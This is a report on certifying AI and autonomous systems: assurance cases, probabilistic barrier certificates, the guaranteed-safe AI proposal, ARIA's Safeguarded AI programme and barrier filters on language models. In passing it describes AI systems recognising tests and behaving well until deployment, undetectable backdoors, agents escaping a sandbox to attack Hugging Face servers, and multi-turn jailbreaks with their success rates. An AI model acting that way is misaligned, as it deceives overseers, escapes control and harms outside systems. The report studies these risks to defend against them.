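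This is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference, which Bloomfield and Rushby use to explain why aircraft certification works. If assessors are 95% confident that a system has no critical fault and then see n hours without failure, the worst-case probability of another 10n hours without failure is about 96%. A few aircraft fly for a few months first, and their record supports the next, larger stage, so regulators don't need assurance for a whole fleet's lifetime on the first day.

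All of this holds only if the tests would expose a false premise. If the model is wrong about rain, for example, 370 clean drives in dry weather are no evidence against that fault. The assessor also needs to justify the initial doubt, because choosing 0.1% without a reason assumes the conclusion.

### Exposure across a fleet

Whether a per-ride bound on the probability of failure is low enough depends on the number of rides. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune (November 2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…*. At that volume, a bound of one failure in a million rides allows an average of one failure every two weeks, or 26 a year. Limiting the average to one failure in ten years would require a bound of about four in a billion.

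Doubt accumulates differently. Some premises are true or false for every car at once, such as the correctness of the theorem, the checker and the software. If the doubt about these is 0.1%, it is still 0.1% after a billion rides. Other premises can fail on a single ride, as when mud covers a camera, and those failures grow with the number of rides just as b does. If mud defeats the sensors on one ride in 100,000, that is five rides a week. Over N rides, the probability of any failure is therefore at most

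N × (b + lapses per ride) + doubt about the shared premises.

The bound of e^−990 does have some value, because multiplying it by any realistic number of rides still gives practically zero, whereas a bound of one in a million per ride would become useless for the fleet within a few weeks. If the developer could also prevent lapses on individual rides, the chance of any failure in the fleet's lifetime would stay at about 0.1%.

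But if a shared premise is false, every car has the same weakness, and the cars may fail at the same time. Doubt also builds up across products. Rushby notes that if regulators are 90% confident in each of ten aircraft types, they should expect one of the ten to have faults.

### Deduction and Assurance 2.0

Rushby wants subclaims to imply the claim above them. If they only suggest it, some assumption must be missing, and adding the right one would make the step deductive. Developers should state the missing assumption if they know it; otherwise, they can't tell how much doubt it represents. Deductive steps also let a reviewer check a very large case one step at a time.

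For example, the reasonable-sounding argument "A verifier accepted the certificate, so the car is probably safe" leaves all six premises unstated. Writing the argument as a deduction places its uncertainty in explicit premises that people can investigate separately.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) builds a method on this idea. Its creators had seen assurance cases run into difficulty when applied to autonomous systems that use machine learning. Developers construct the argument from a few standard kinds of step, each of which can have a side-claim stating the conditions under which it is valid. Reviewers then search for defeaters, and the team must refute each one or accept it as a residual doubt with negligible consequences. The case is complete when it is indefeasible, meaning nobody can think of credible new information that would change the decision.

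The method keeps mathematical proofs outside the argument and brings in their results as evidence, in two steps. The first step records a measured result, such as "the verifier accepted certificate V for model M". The second infers a useful claim about the system from that result, such as "the car leaves its lane with probability at most b". The premises about the model, sensors, software and use belong in the second step's side-claim.

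Under Assurance 2.0, assessors judge evidence by how well it distinguishes a claim C from its negation. One measure is the logarithm of P(E | C)/P(E | not C), where E is the evidence. A verifier's acceptance is very strong evidence for a claim about the model, because a sound verifier never accepts an invalid certificate. It may be weak evidence for a claim about the real car. Suppose nine in ten unsafe cars are unsafe because their models are wrong, and the verifier accepts those models as often as it accepts the models of safe cars. Acceptance is then only 1.1 times as likely for a safe car as for an unsafe one. If model error explained one unsafe car in ten, the ratio would be 10. Reducing model error therefore makes the certificate stronger evidence about the real car.

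Residual doubts also need more care with certificates than with ordinary software. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved warnings from a code-analysis program might be acceptable where 100 would not. The same tolerance would be wrong for unresolved cells in a certificate's state space, because every drive may pass through them. The same is true of the states that a PAC guarantee leaves uncovered.

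### False confidence and false precision

One worry among critics is that people will mistake a proof about a formal model for a proof about a machine. Littlewood and Strigini gave this warning in 1993. Bloomfield and Rushby accept it, so they require the safety case to include claims about the specification, the tools and the assumptions alongside the proof. Kang and Kim likewise see a proof as moving risk into the checker, the mathematical theory, the definitions and the link between the model and the deployed system. They think this is worthwhile because the first three can be shared among many proofs.

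The reply is right that a deductive argument makes a stated assumption easy to attack, but such an argument can't reveal an unstated one. Adding the premise "These are the only hazards" makes the step deductively valid, however poor the hazard analysis was.

The other worry is about putting numbers on confidence. In a 2017 study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for this and found implausible results for all of them. In one kind of example, 19 of a claim's 20 subclaims are almost certain and one is very doubtful, yet the method still gives the claim high confidence. In another, reducing confidence that a hazard list is complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowers confidence that the system is safe only from 90% to 86%.

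Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject both cases before calculating any confidence, because a subclaim that assessors disbelieve makes the argument unsound. In the second example, their method also multiplies by the confidence in the side-claim, which lowers the figure to about 0.009%. This handles plainly false subclaims, but assessors can still combine moderately doubtful ones with the wrong formula. Their report averages three subclaims, "the software passed its tests" at 97%, "the specification is correct" at 99% and "the test oracle is correct" at 92%, to get 96%. The claim seems to need all three, and if they were independent, the confidence that all three hold would be 88%. Bloomfield and Rushby then replace the average with a Bayesian network, which models how the subclaims depend on one another.

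A certificate needs all six premises to hold, so averaging the confidence in each would be badly misleading. If five have 99% confidence and one has 50%, the average is 91%, but adding up the doubts (five of 1% and one of 50%) guarantees only that confidence in all six together is at least 45%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum of doubts for general use, because in a large argument it drives confidence in the top claim towards zero. That objection is fair for large arguments, but for a list as short as this one, the sum is easy to explain and doesn't assume the premises are independent.

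*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how low such figures can be. The claim that a company would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week rests on three subclaims: the company detects new attacks within a day, updates the safety case within five days, and takes the system offline within one more. Confidence in these subclaims is 48%, 81% and 56%, respectively. If each figure is conditional on the success of the previous step, as Bloomfield and Rushby read them, confidence in the main claim is their product, 22%.

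Practitioners are wary of numbers too. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe an alternative that counts resolved defeaters, where "5|6" means that five of six are resolved. For a certificate, this count omits the most important fact, whether the unresolved defeater concerns a rounding error or the camera. Bloomfield and Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can capture confidence.

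### A highway proof and its simulator

Prebet and colleagues tested much of this chain on a simulated car. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to study one car following another in a single lane. The rear car may keep its speed or accelerate only if it could still stop in time when the front car brakes as hard as possible. This condition assumes that the rear car starts braking after the longest allowed delay and brakes only as hard as its guaranteed minimum.

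Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the following car is guaranteed to brake at only 5. The front car needs 56 metres to stop and the follower needs 90. With a delay of one second, the follower covers another 30 metres before braking, so it may hold its speed only if the gap exceeds 64 metres. The proof shows that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front, however long the trip. The proof contains no probabilities, and the condition that a safe stop remains possible acts as a barrier.

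The team then trained a neural network to drive the car and searched for inputs where it broke the rule. The search took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of such inputs. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. In 1,000 random trials where the car in front braked hard, the car driven by the network crashed 99.6% of the time. A monitor derived from the proof reduced that to zero by replacing unsafe actions.

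A second network, trained with more emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 trials. By the rule of three, that puts its failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The formal search found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations from them produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic. The two results are compatible because the dangerous starting states can be rare in random trials, and an assessor who saw only the trials would not have known about them.

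The work also exposed false premises. In the simulator's default settings, the "brake" command lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes. At 10 metres per second with a target of 20, the command lowered the target to 15, so the car accelerated. The proof did not apply to that command, so the team changed the settings and trained a new network. Later, 181 of the second network's crashes in ordinary traffic happened even though the car braked, which should have been impossible under the proof. The simulator had calculated motion in time steps that were too coarse, and finer steps removed those crashes.

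Some premises remained unverified. One version of the safeguard was supposed to act only while the surroundings behaved as the model predicted. The simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched the safeguard off in most states, so the team relaxed the check. The monitor also ran as ordinary Python code, without the verified compilation that its design allows, and the team did not test the system on a real car.

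*Assuring Transformative Technologies* (Bloomfield, 2024) identified similar doubts when it reconstructed the safety argument for HARDENS, a demonstration of a nuclear reactor shutdown system built with formal methods. Ten reusable patterns of argument explained the core of the case. The possible defeaters were mostly where the proofs connected to the rest of the system. They included steps where engineers had translated one formal description into another without proving that the two matched, and handwritten code for the display and self-tests.

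### What Waymo's record shows

Fortune reports that in more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A record like this needs no model of the car, and it covers far more than any certificate for a learned controller because it tests the sensors, software, maps and surroundings together.

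A driving record has the same limits as any average. If a type of failure had never happened in 270 million miles, its rate could still be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. The record also reflects the roads and software used, and may provide little evidence about situations that rarely arose.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets. Both the closure incidents and Waymo's low injury rate are evidence about its safety.

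A certificate would have had a similar problem. If its model assumed an open road, the bound would have stopped applying when the cars entered the closure, perhaps without any sign. Staying in the lane is also not enough for safety when the lane is closed. To claim safety there, a developer would need either a model that includes closures or a monitor that recognises them, and the monitor would depend on the same kind of perception that has to recognise the cones and the police cars.

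### Standards and regulators

No regulator appears to have approved a controller based on a neural certificate. Formal proof in general is better established. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the aviation guidelines DO-178C, lets developers of conventional software replace some tests with proof. The York guidance allows this for learned models too, but it comes from a university and has no regulatory approval. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has worked with Bloomfield's team on using assurance cases to license digital safety systems. That project used the HARDENS study as an example, but the study's stated aims did not include judging whether the system would be acceptable.

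Rushby explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires aircraft systems to be deterministic and considers adaptive control too unpredictable. An airliner may instead carry as many as 30 separately certified control laws, with complex rules for switching between them. A learned controller whose weights no longer change is a fixed function, so it at least avoids the objection to adaptive control, unless it is retrained in service.

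A deeper disagreement concerns what regulators should want. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby require a thorough understanding of how critical components work internally. A certificate can bound a network's behaviour without explaining any of its 33,000 weights, so it could satisfy a regulator who wants a bound on behaviour but not one who wants an account of the design.

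*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) argues that developers should aim for the safe use of AI before safe AI. On that view, the best candidate for a certificate is a simple backup controller with a monitor that decides when to use it, while the learned controller provides performance. The backup could have few enough state variables for current verifiers to handle, and its designers could explain how it works. The monitor would still have to recognise danger in time, using sensors that the proof assumes work correctly.

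## The proposal to extend certificates to general AI systems

So far, engineers have built certificates for machines whose state can be described by a few numbers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers offer the same kind of evidence for AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. Seventeen researchers wrote the paper, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known in AI, and Alessandro Abate, who also works on supermartingale certificates.

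Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A saboteur can give a network a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it is deployed. Powerful AI is also likely to change the world it operates in, so earlier tests would no longer match the conditions of use. They conclude that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety quantitatively, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

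A proof avoids some of these problems because it covers every state in a model at once, leaving no test conditions for the system to recognise, but it doesn't cover anything the model leaves out.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable and how much risk of unacceptable ones society will tolerate, ideally after public deliberation. A verifier then shows, in a form others can audit, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

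The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the engineers are unsure, it should over-approximate by allowing more behaviour than the real world can produce. It also has to handle both uncertainty with known odds, as with a fair die, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds, as with a new kind of fraud.

A supermartingale certificate could do the verifier's job. Let the state x include everything the model tracks, including the AI system's own memory. As with the ambiguity sets for unknown noise, the engineer replaces the single probability law for the next state with a set of laws and looks for a nonnegative function V such that

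E_P[V(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ V(x) for every law P in the set.

With the usual limits on V at initial and forbidden states, Ville's inequality again bounds the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state. The law may change from step to step, even in response to what the AI system has just done, and V still doesn't rise on average as long as each new law belongs to the set. The bound therefore holds even when people adapt to the system, if the engineer has allowed for everything they might do.

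The definition also allows weaker guarantees. When nobody can find a proof, the verifier may instead supply an estimate of the risk that converges to a valid upper bound as computing time grows. Unless its error is also limited, this estimate can be wrong by any amount when the computation stops. A safety case that relies on such an estimate should not describe it as a bound.

### Finding a proof and checking one

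Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, explain why an untrusted AI system could help certify itself. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but a simple program can check one. However capable a system becomes, it cannot prove a falsehood, so people could accept its proofs without trusting its motives.

The proposal relies on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Each program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification, and secure hardware does not run a program without one. A drone would not take off, and a DNA synthesiser would not start, until its hardware had checked the proof.

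Checking a written proof, such as one in Lean, is much easier than finding it, but the difference is much smaller for a neural certificate. The function V is only half of a proof. An assessor who receives V avoids the training and the failed attempts but must still check V at every state, and the computation required grows steeply with the number of variables.

Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this problem by expecting that powerful deployed programs will generally not be neural networks. They consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs. If that worked, there would be much less need for certificates of learned controllers. But it requires extracting what a large network has learned and expressing it as a readable program, which in 2023 was a hope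 based on early interpretability research.

### From a car to a purchasing agent

The lane-keeping car's state consisted of its offset, heading and speed, and its unsafe set was a range of offsets. Suppose instead that a company lets an AI agent read suppliers' emails and pay their invoices, and wants to certify that the agent will rarely pay a fraudster.

The first difficulty is that the agent's state has no short list of coordinates, because its next action depends on all the text in its memory. Even a crude summary of 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 possible values, while the largest fully proved certificates for random systems cover about five variables. An engineer can instead track a few quantities, such as the amount paid today. This is sound if the smaller model allows everything the full system could do, but a model that leaves out the text of an email must allow for any response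 the agent might make to it.

The people who write the emails also adapt. Let B be 0 until the first fraudulent payment and 1 from then on. If each email fools the agent with probability at most q, whatever has happened before, then B rises by at most q per email on average, and the probability of fraud within N emails is at most qN. Suppose an engineer estimates from last month's emails that q is 0.001. The bound for 100 emails is then 10%. But if a fraudster discovers a wording that works half the time, q must be at least 0.5, and the bound reaches 100% after two emails. To cover every possible wording, the engineer has to set q close to 1, and the certificate is then still valid but its bound is too weak to be useful.

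Harm is also hard to write as a set of states. For example, an invoice for a service that nobody delivered looks the same as a genuine one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications at once. One proposal, from *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), is to bound the probability that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing.

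Harm caused by the AI system can be expressed as a set of states by running two copies of the world model side by side under the same disturbances, with the system active in the first and idle in the second. The unsafe set contains every pair of states in which a person is hurt in the first copy but not in the second. But this doubles the number of variables, so a verifier that can barely handle a five-variable model can't handle the resulting ten-variable one.

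Finally, the company will update the agent. A certificate for one set of weights doesn't cover the next, and an agent that learns as it works may change every day. In principle the weights could become part of the state, but that would add millions or billions of variables.

For these reasons, a certificate for the agent itself is not yet feasible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes current methods for quantitative verification as a whole as neither common nor practical for frontier AI systems.

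### Dickson's objections and the case for narrower guarantees

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on both papers, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that no engineered system comes with a proof of its behaviour in the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain software faults, but they had not proved that it would land. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

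Dickson's second main objection is complexity. To prove that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone, one would need to predict its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. Collecting the data is another obstacle, since Google's researchers needed years and 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain. Misinformation may be even harder to rule out, because a true statement can mislead when someone posts it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where its answers will end up.

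Dickson also describes the advocates as seeking failure rates of zero. That description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, because they write of making harm provably impossible, while Dalrymple and colleagues' definition accepts an upper bound on the probability of harm. But a bound still requires a world model, so the objection about complexity applies to both.

One reply is to prove a narrower property. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the proposal for DNA machines was to stop them from making certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. The machine compares each order with a list and refuses any match, and an engineer can prove that the software never skips the comparison. Such a proof closes off one route to disaster, but it doesn't cover unlisted pathogens or a customer who orders harmless-looking fragments and joins them.

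Over-approximation works best for narrow guarantees like this one. The machine refuses the listed sequences whatever the customer wants, so a model can safely include the worst possible intentions. The purchasing agent's certificate became useless because the agent's safety depended on how people behaved.

Another reply is to certify the equipment around the AI system. Suppose the company's payment software blocks any payment that would take the day's total above £50. The agent can then lose at most £1,500 in 30 days, however clever the fraudsters are and whatever the agent has learned. The proof has to track only the day's total. Like the proof behind a runtime filter, it also remains valid after every update to the agent.

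For physical systems, Dalrymple proposes a certified backup controller with a monitor that determines when the system switches to it. This is the arrangement that seemed most suitable for a certificate earlier in this report.

The difficulty is making sure that every dangerous action passes through the guard. A £50 limit does not stop the agent from emailing the company's price list to a rival. Kang and Kim make the same point about sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test AI agents. With a sandbox, engineers have to check whether the monitor covers every way out instead of whether the program is safe. They can check this directly if they can list the ways out and the list matches the deployed system. The list did not match the system in OpenAI's test environment in July 2026. After the escape through the package registry, about 700 agents attacked the AI company Hugging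 Face and ran code on dozens of its servers.

A commenter on Dickson's essay extended this point to a program that sends a series of ordinary requests and happens to trigger an unknown fault in someone else's database. Proving that a program never does this would require a formal description of every system it might contact. Omohundro replied that the aim was to make society's infrastructure secure against attack by AI. That goal is more modest, and it is much more tractable because the owner of the database can prove things about it. Another participant observed that an AI system trying to take control could build its own infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this problem was potentially huge.

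Dickson's last objection, which applies even to modest guarantees, is that a customer who receives a valid proof about a DNA machine still has to know that it describes the machine on the bench, with no substituted parts or hidden access. The customer has no direct way to check this for a chatbot on a remote server. Dickson expects such proofs to require continuous physical inspection. Cryptographic methods might reduce that burden for software, but they can't verify that a sensor is clean or that a valve closes.

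### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which David Dalrymple directed when it began in 2024. The programme's original thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools that would build a world model with human experts, search for proofs, and train a controller that a verifier could check. The thesis listed barrier certificates and reach-avoid supermartingales among the kinds of proof the gatekeeper might use.

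The plan also had a diplomatic purpose. Dalrymple hoped it would create a scientific consensus that countries and companies could use their most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. According to a simple game-theoretic model in the thesis, agreeing to this restriction would be rational if the route to safety took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. A successful demonstration was meant to persuade countries and companies that both conditions held.

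The first applications had to be much narrower than general AI systems. They were limited to problems that scientists already understood well, whose outcomes did not depend too sensitively on starting conditions, and whose main difficulty was the number of interacting parts. These conditions allow balancing an electricity grid but exclude an assistant that answers any question from any person.

Nora Ammann now directs the programme and published a new thesis in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, which led the agency to move £18 million, nearly a third of the total budget, from fine-tuning machine learning models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

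Its first applications are in cybersecurity. An earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. The obstacle was the labour needed to write the proofs, which Ammann expects AI agents to reduce.

This greatly changes what the proofs are for. The original gatekeeper would have stood between a powerful AI system and the world. The new tools would mostly verify software and equipment that such a system might attack, or software that AI agents have written. Both approaches could reduce the danger, but verifying an electricity network doesn't show that any particular AI system is safe to deploy. Formal verification of software is an established field with working examples, so ARIA has moved towards the part of its plan with better evidence.

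The programme is still interested in controllers. The 2026 thesis still lists reach-avoid supermartingales among the certificates its tools should support, and still describes a main controller with a monitor and a certified backup. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists two active projects close to the subject: Mirco Giacobbe's at the University of Birmingham, on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, and Abate's at Oxford, on the formal certification of AI agents.

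Both researchers have published relevant work during the programme, though it is unclear which papers the grants supported. They wrote *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* with Roy. Giacobbe also worked with Neustroev and colleagues on continuous-time certificates, and Abate worked on certificates made from value functions. Both methods were tested only on small systems. This work expands what a certificate can express, but certificates are still far from covering a national electricity grid, let alone a general AI agent.

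Composing certificates might make large systems easier to certify. If an engineer can certify each component separately, given limits on what its neighbours do, then a system of 100 components with two variables each becomes 100 two-variable problems instead of one 200-variable problem. Capucci and Myers, who each lead an ARIA project, published a paper in April 2026 on composing Lyapunov functions, a related kind of certificate that proves stability. Electricity grids and factories are natural candidates for this approach because they consist of parts with known connections. A trained neural network has layers, but nobody designed them as components with separate functions.

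### What AI-written proofs change

In the 2024 debate, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast now looks cautious. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). In October, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company's agents took 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

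Both projects started from proofs that people had already written, whereas a new controller has no existing proof to start from. But AI can also find new proofs. In the same month, OpenAI released 719 mathematical manuscripts from a model that had worked on about 4,000 problems, and many came with proofs in Lean.

The work of writing proofs is no longer a good reason to dismiss these proposals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification ninth in importance on its research agenda and expects coding agents to make it practical for many parts of the infrastructure around AI that previously took too much work to verify. It also warns that verification cannot remove all risk. A payment limit, a login system or a sandbox could plausibly come with a proof soon, because people designed them with rules that can be used in a proof.

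Trained networks are a harder case. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is long, but it covers whole families of numbers at once by using structure that mathematicians discovered over centuries. A controller with 33,000 learned weights may have no comparable structure, and then even an excellent prover would have to work through millions of cells. AI might discover patterns in such networks that make short proofs possible. The mathematical results of 2026 are encouraging, but they don't show that those patterns exist.

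Kang and Kim prove that improving the system that proposes candidates changes how soon a successful one is found, but not which questions the checker can settle. A failed search by an AI prover therefore still means only "unknown". An attacker has an easier task, because one working exploit is enough to show that the system is unsafe.

People must also decide whether a checked proof proves the right thing. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to read. It says that no positive whole numbers satisfy x^n + y^n = z^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. A safety theorem for an electricity grid would have to describe the generators, the transformers, the weather and the operators, and define an unacceptable blackout. If that took 1,000 pages, people would have to check every page against the real grid, because no proof checker could do so.

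AI can help to draft those pages and search for odd cases that a reader would miss. But if it leaves out a cause of blackouts, Lean will still accept the proof. Dickson conceded in 2024 that AI would probably help with proving, but he saw much less evidence that it would help with modelling and specification. AI's successes in mathematics support his view of proving but barely test his doubts about modelling and specification. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proof-writing expands, and ARIA is funding tools that help people to examine them. How much risk is acceptable, and who has a say in it, are political questions that ARIA addresses in a separate strand of work.

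### What incompleteness results do and do not rule out

Several recent papers argue that mathematical logic sets limits on AI safety. The most prominent is by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2026, NIST announced it as a proof that "no finite set of guardrails" can withstand every adversarial prompt. If that were a theorem, it would count against any fixed gatekeeper that takes instructions in ordinary language.

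Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Some strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Suppose a proof system could show, for some large n, that no program of n bits or fewer outputs a particular string x. A short program could then search through the system's proofs until it found one of this kind, then print x. That program needs only a fixed part plus enough bits to write down n, which is 30 bits if n is a billion. The program would therefore be shorter than n bits and output x, contradicting the proof. So for large n, no sound system can prove such a statement about any string, even though it is true of infinitely many.

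Vassilev applies this to prompts that a policy forbids. The checker can't prove that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than n bits, even though this is true. That statement is about the length of programs, not whether the guardrail blocks the prompt. The prompts in the proof come from the set that the policy already blocks.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because Vassilev's theorem also applies to chatbots with perfectly robust guardrails. Suppose a bank's chatbot accepts only 20 exact requests, such as "show my balance", and rejects all other text. No adversarial wording can get past that rule, yet the theorem still applies to this chatbot.

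In practice, it is hard to block every harmful request while accepting nearly all harmless ones, because people can express the same intention in endless ways. The evidence for this comes from experience, including the very high success rates Vassilev cites for prompt attacks on AI agents. NIST sensibly advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, and this advice doesn't depend on the theorem.

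*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's work with a similar argument. Hasan considers records that combine an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should obey. A record's complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For large n, no sound formal system can prove that any particular record both complies with the policy and has a complexity above n. Hasan infers that no verifier can certify all the compliant records of high complexity.

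The theorem is correct, but the inference from it fails. For example, a policy might require that a car's speed command not exceed 110 km/h. A record may contain a very complex camera image, but a checker only has to read the speed command and compare two numbers, so it can certify every compliant record. It can't prove that the image is complex, but certifying compliance doesn't require that. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision, which is good advice for other reasons.

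*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a different limit in its title, one that does hold and follows from a classic argument. Suppose that a rulebook certified every safe program and no unsafe one. For any program, one could search in parallel for a certificate and for an input that makes the program misbehave. Exactly one search would succeed, so together they would decide whether any program is safe. Alan Turing's 1936 work rules out such a procedure for programs in general, as Kang and Kim show for safety properties such as never escaping from a sandbox.

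So every sound gatekeeper must leave some safe programs uncertified. This contradicts Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that if no proof of safety exists, a hostile AI system will very likely find a weakness. A program can be safe even if a given formal system contains no proof of its safety. But the gatekeeper can refuse to run any program without a proof, and its errors then reduce usefulness rather than safety. Similarly, when an AI system rewrites itself, a gatekeeper that requires a proof for every update will sometimes reject a harmless improvement.

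Engineers can still prove that a particular system is safe. The x² certificate for the lane-keeping car is a complete proof about its model, and Turing's theorem doesn't affect it. When critics raised the halting problem, Omohundro replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design programs that they are able to verify.

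## Barrier and martingale methods for language models

Nobody has certified a language model the way engineers certify a pendulum controller. But several teams have applied barrier functions to a language model's text or actions, and others use Ville's inequality to monitor a system's failure rate without modelling the system.

A barrier needs a state, a rule for how the state changes, and an unsafe set. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) filters tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) screens each user message. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) and *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adjust numbers inside the network as it computes. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety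 via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that a whole conversation stays safe. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) restricts the tools an AI agent may use.

| Work | State | Source of the dynamics | What counts as unsafe | What the theorem covers |
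|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyaoka and Inoue | The text so far | Exact, since each step adds one token | A negative score from a text classifier | The score never becomes negative |
| Hu and colleagues | 768 numbers that summarise the conversation | Networks fitted to recorded conversations | A prediction trained on GPT-4o's ratings | Safety, if the prediction is safe for every possible next message |
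| Tran and colleagues | The output of one layer of the network | An assumption that steering sets the next state directly | Classifiers trained on labelled answers | A one-step condition on the classifiers' scores |
| Singh and colleagues | All tokens, as they pass through the layers | An idealised, continuous model of the network | A toxicity score above a threshold | The score keeps a set distance from the threshold |
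| Liu and colleagues | A numerical summary of the conversation | Sampled replies | Replies that a harmful-content detector flags | A probability of staying safe for several turns |
| Baheri and Wei | Yes-or-no facts about the agent's situation | Logs of earlier tasks | Facts that an engineer chooses | A bound on the probability of harm within a task |

### When the theorem is about a score

Adding a token to a text involves no modelling error, so the dynamics in CBF-LLM are exact. The unsafe set is harder, because nobody has a formula for harmful text. Miyaoka and Inoue use a classifier, a second network that gives text x a score h(x), with zero or more meaning acceptable. The language model may add token t only if

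h(x followed by t) ≥ γh(x),

where γ lies between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.5 and γ is 0.8, the next token must leave the score at 0.4 or higher. The filter gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest. As long as some token passes, a text that starts with an acceptable score always keeps one.

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, tried this with a sentiment classifier, aiming for positive text. They gave Llama 3 the openings of 50 Reddit posts that it would otherwise have continued in a non-positive way, and another language model rated the results. Average positivity rose from 0.24 without the filter to between 0.35 and 0.39 for values of γ from 0 to 0.8, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1. The filter had kept the classifier's score positive throughout, so the classifier and the judge evidently applied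 different standards for positive text.

With γ = 1, the score can never fall. Positivity rose to 0.66, but one text ended in a string of cheerful hashtags. Setting γ = 0, which only blocks tokens that would make the score negative, worked about as well as the settings up to 0.8, so the barrier inequality added little to plain blocking.

Hu and colleagues built a filter against jailbreaks in which a user tries to talk a model into a harmful answer over several messages. They recorded such conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, had GPT-4o rate each reply for harm, and trained a network to predict whether the next reply would be unsafe. The filter blocks a message if the predicted risk is too high. Three published attack methods succeeded against GPT-4o 56.5% to 72.5% of the time without the filter and 3.5% to 32.5% of the time with it. GPT-4o also judged which attacks had succeeded, so the test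 would miss any harms that GPT-4o overlooks. At the same filter setting, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell from 66% to 47% because the filter also blocked exam questions.

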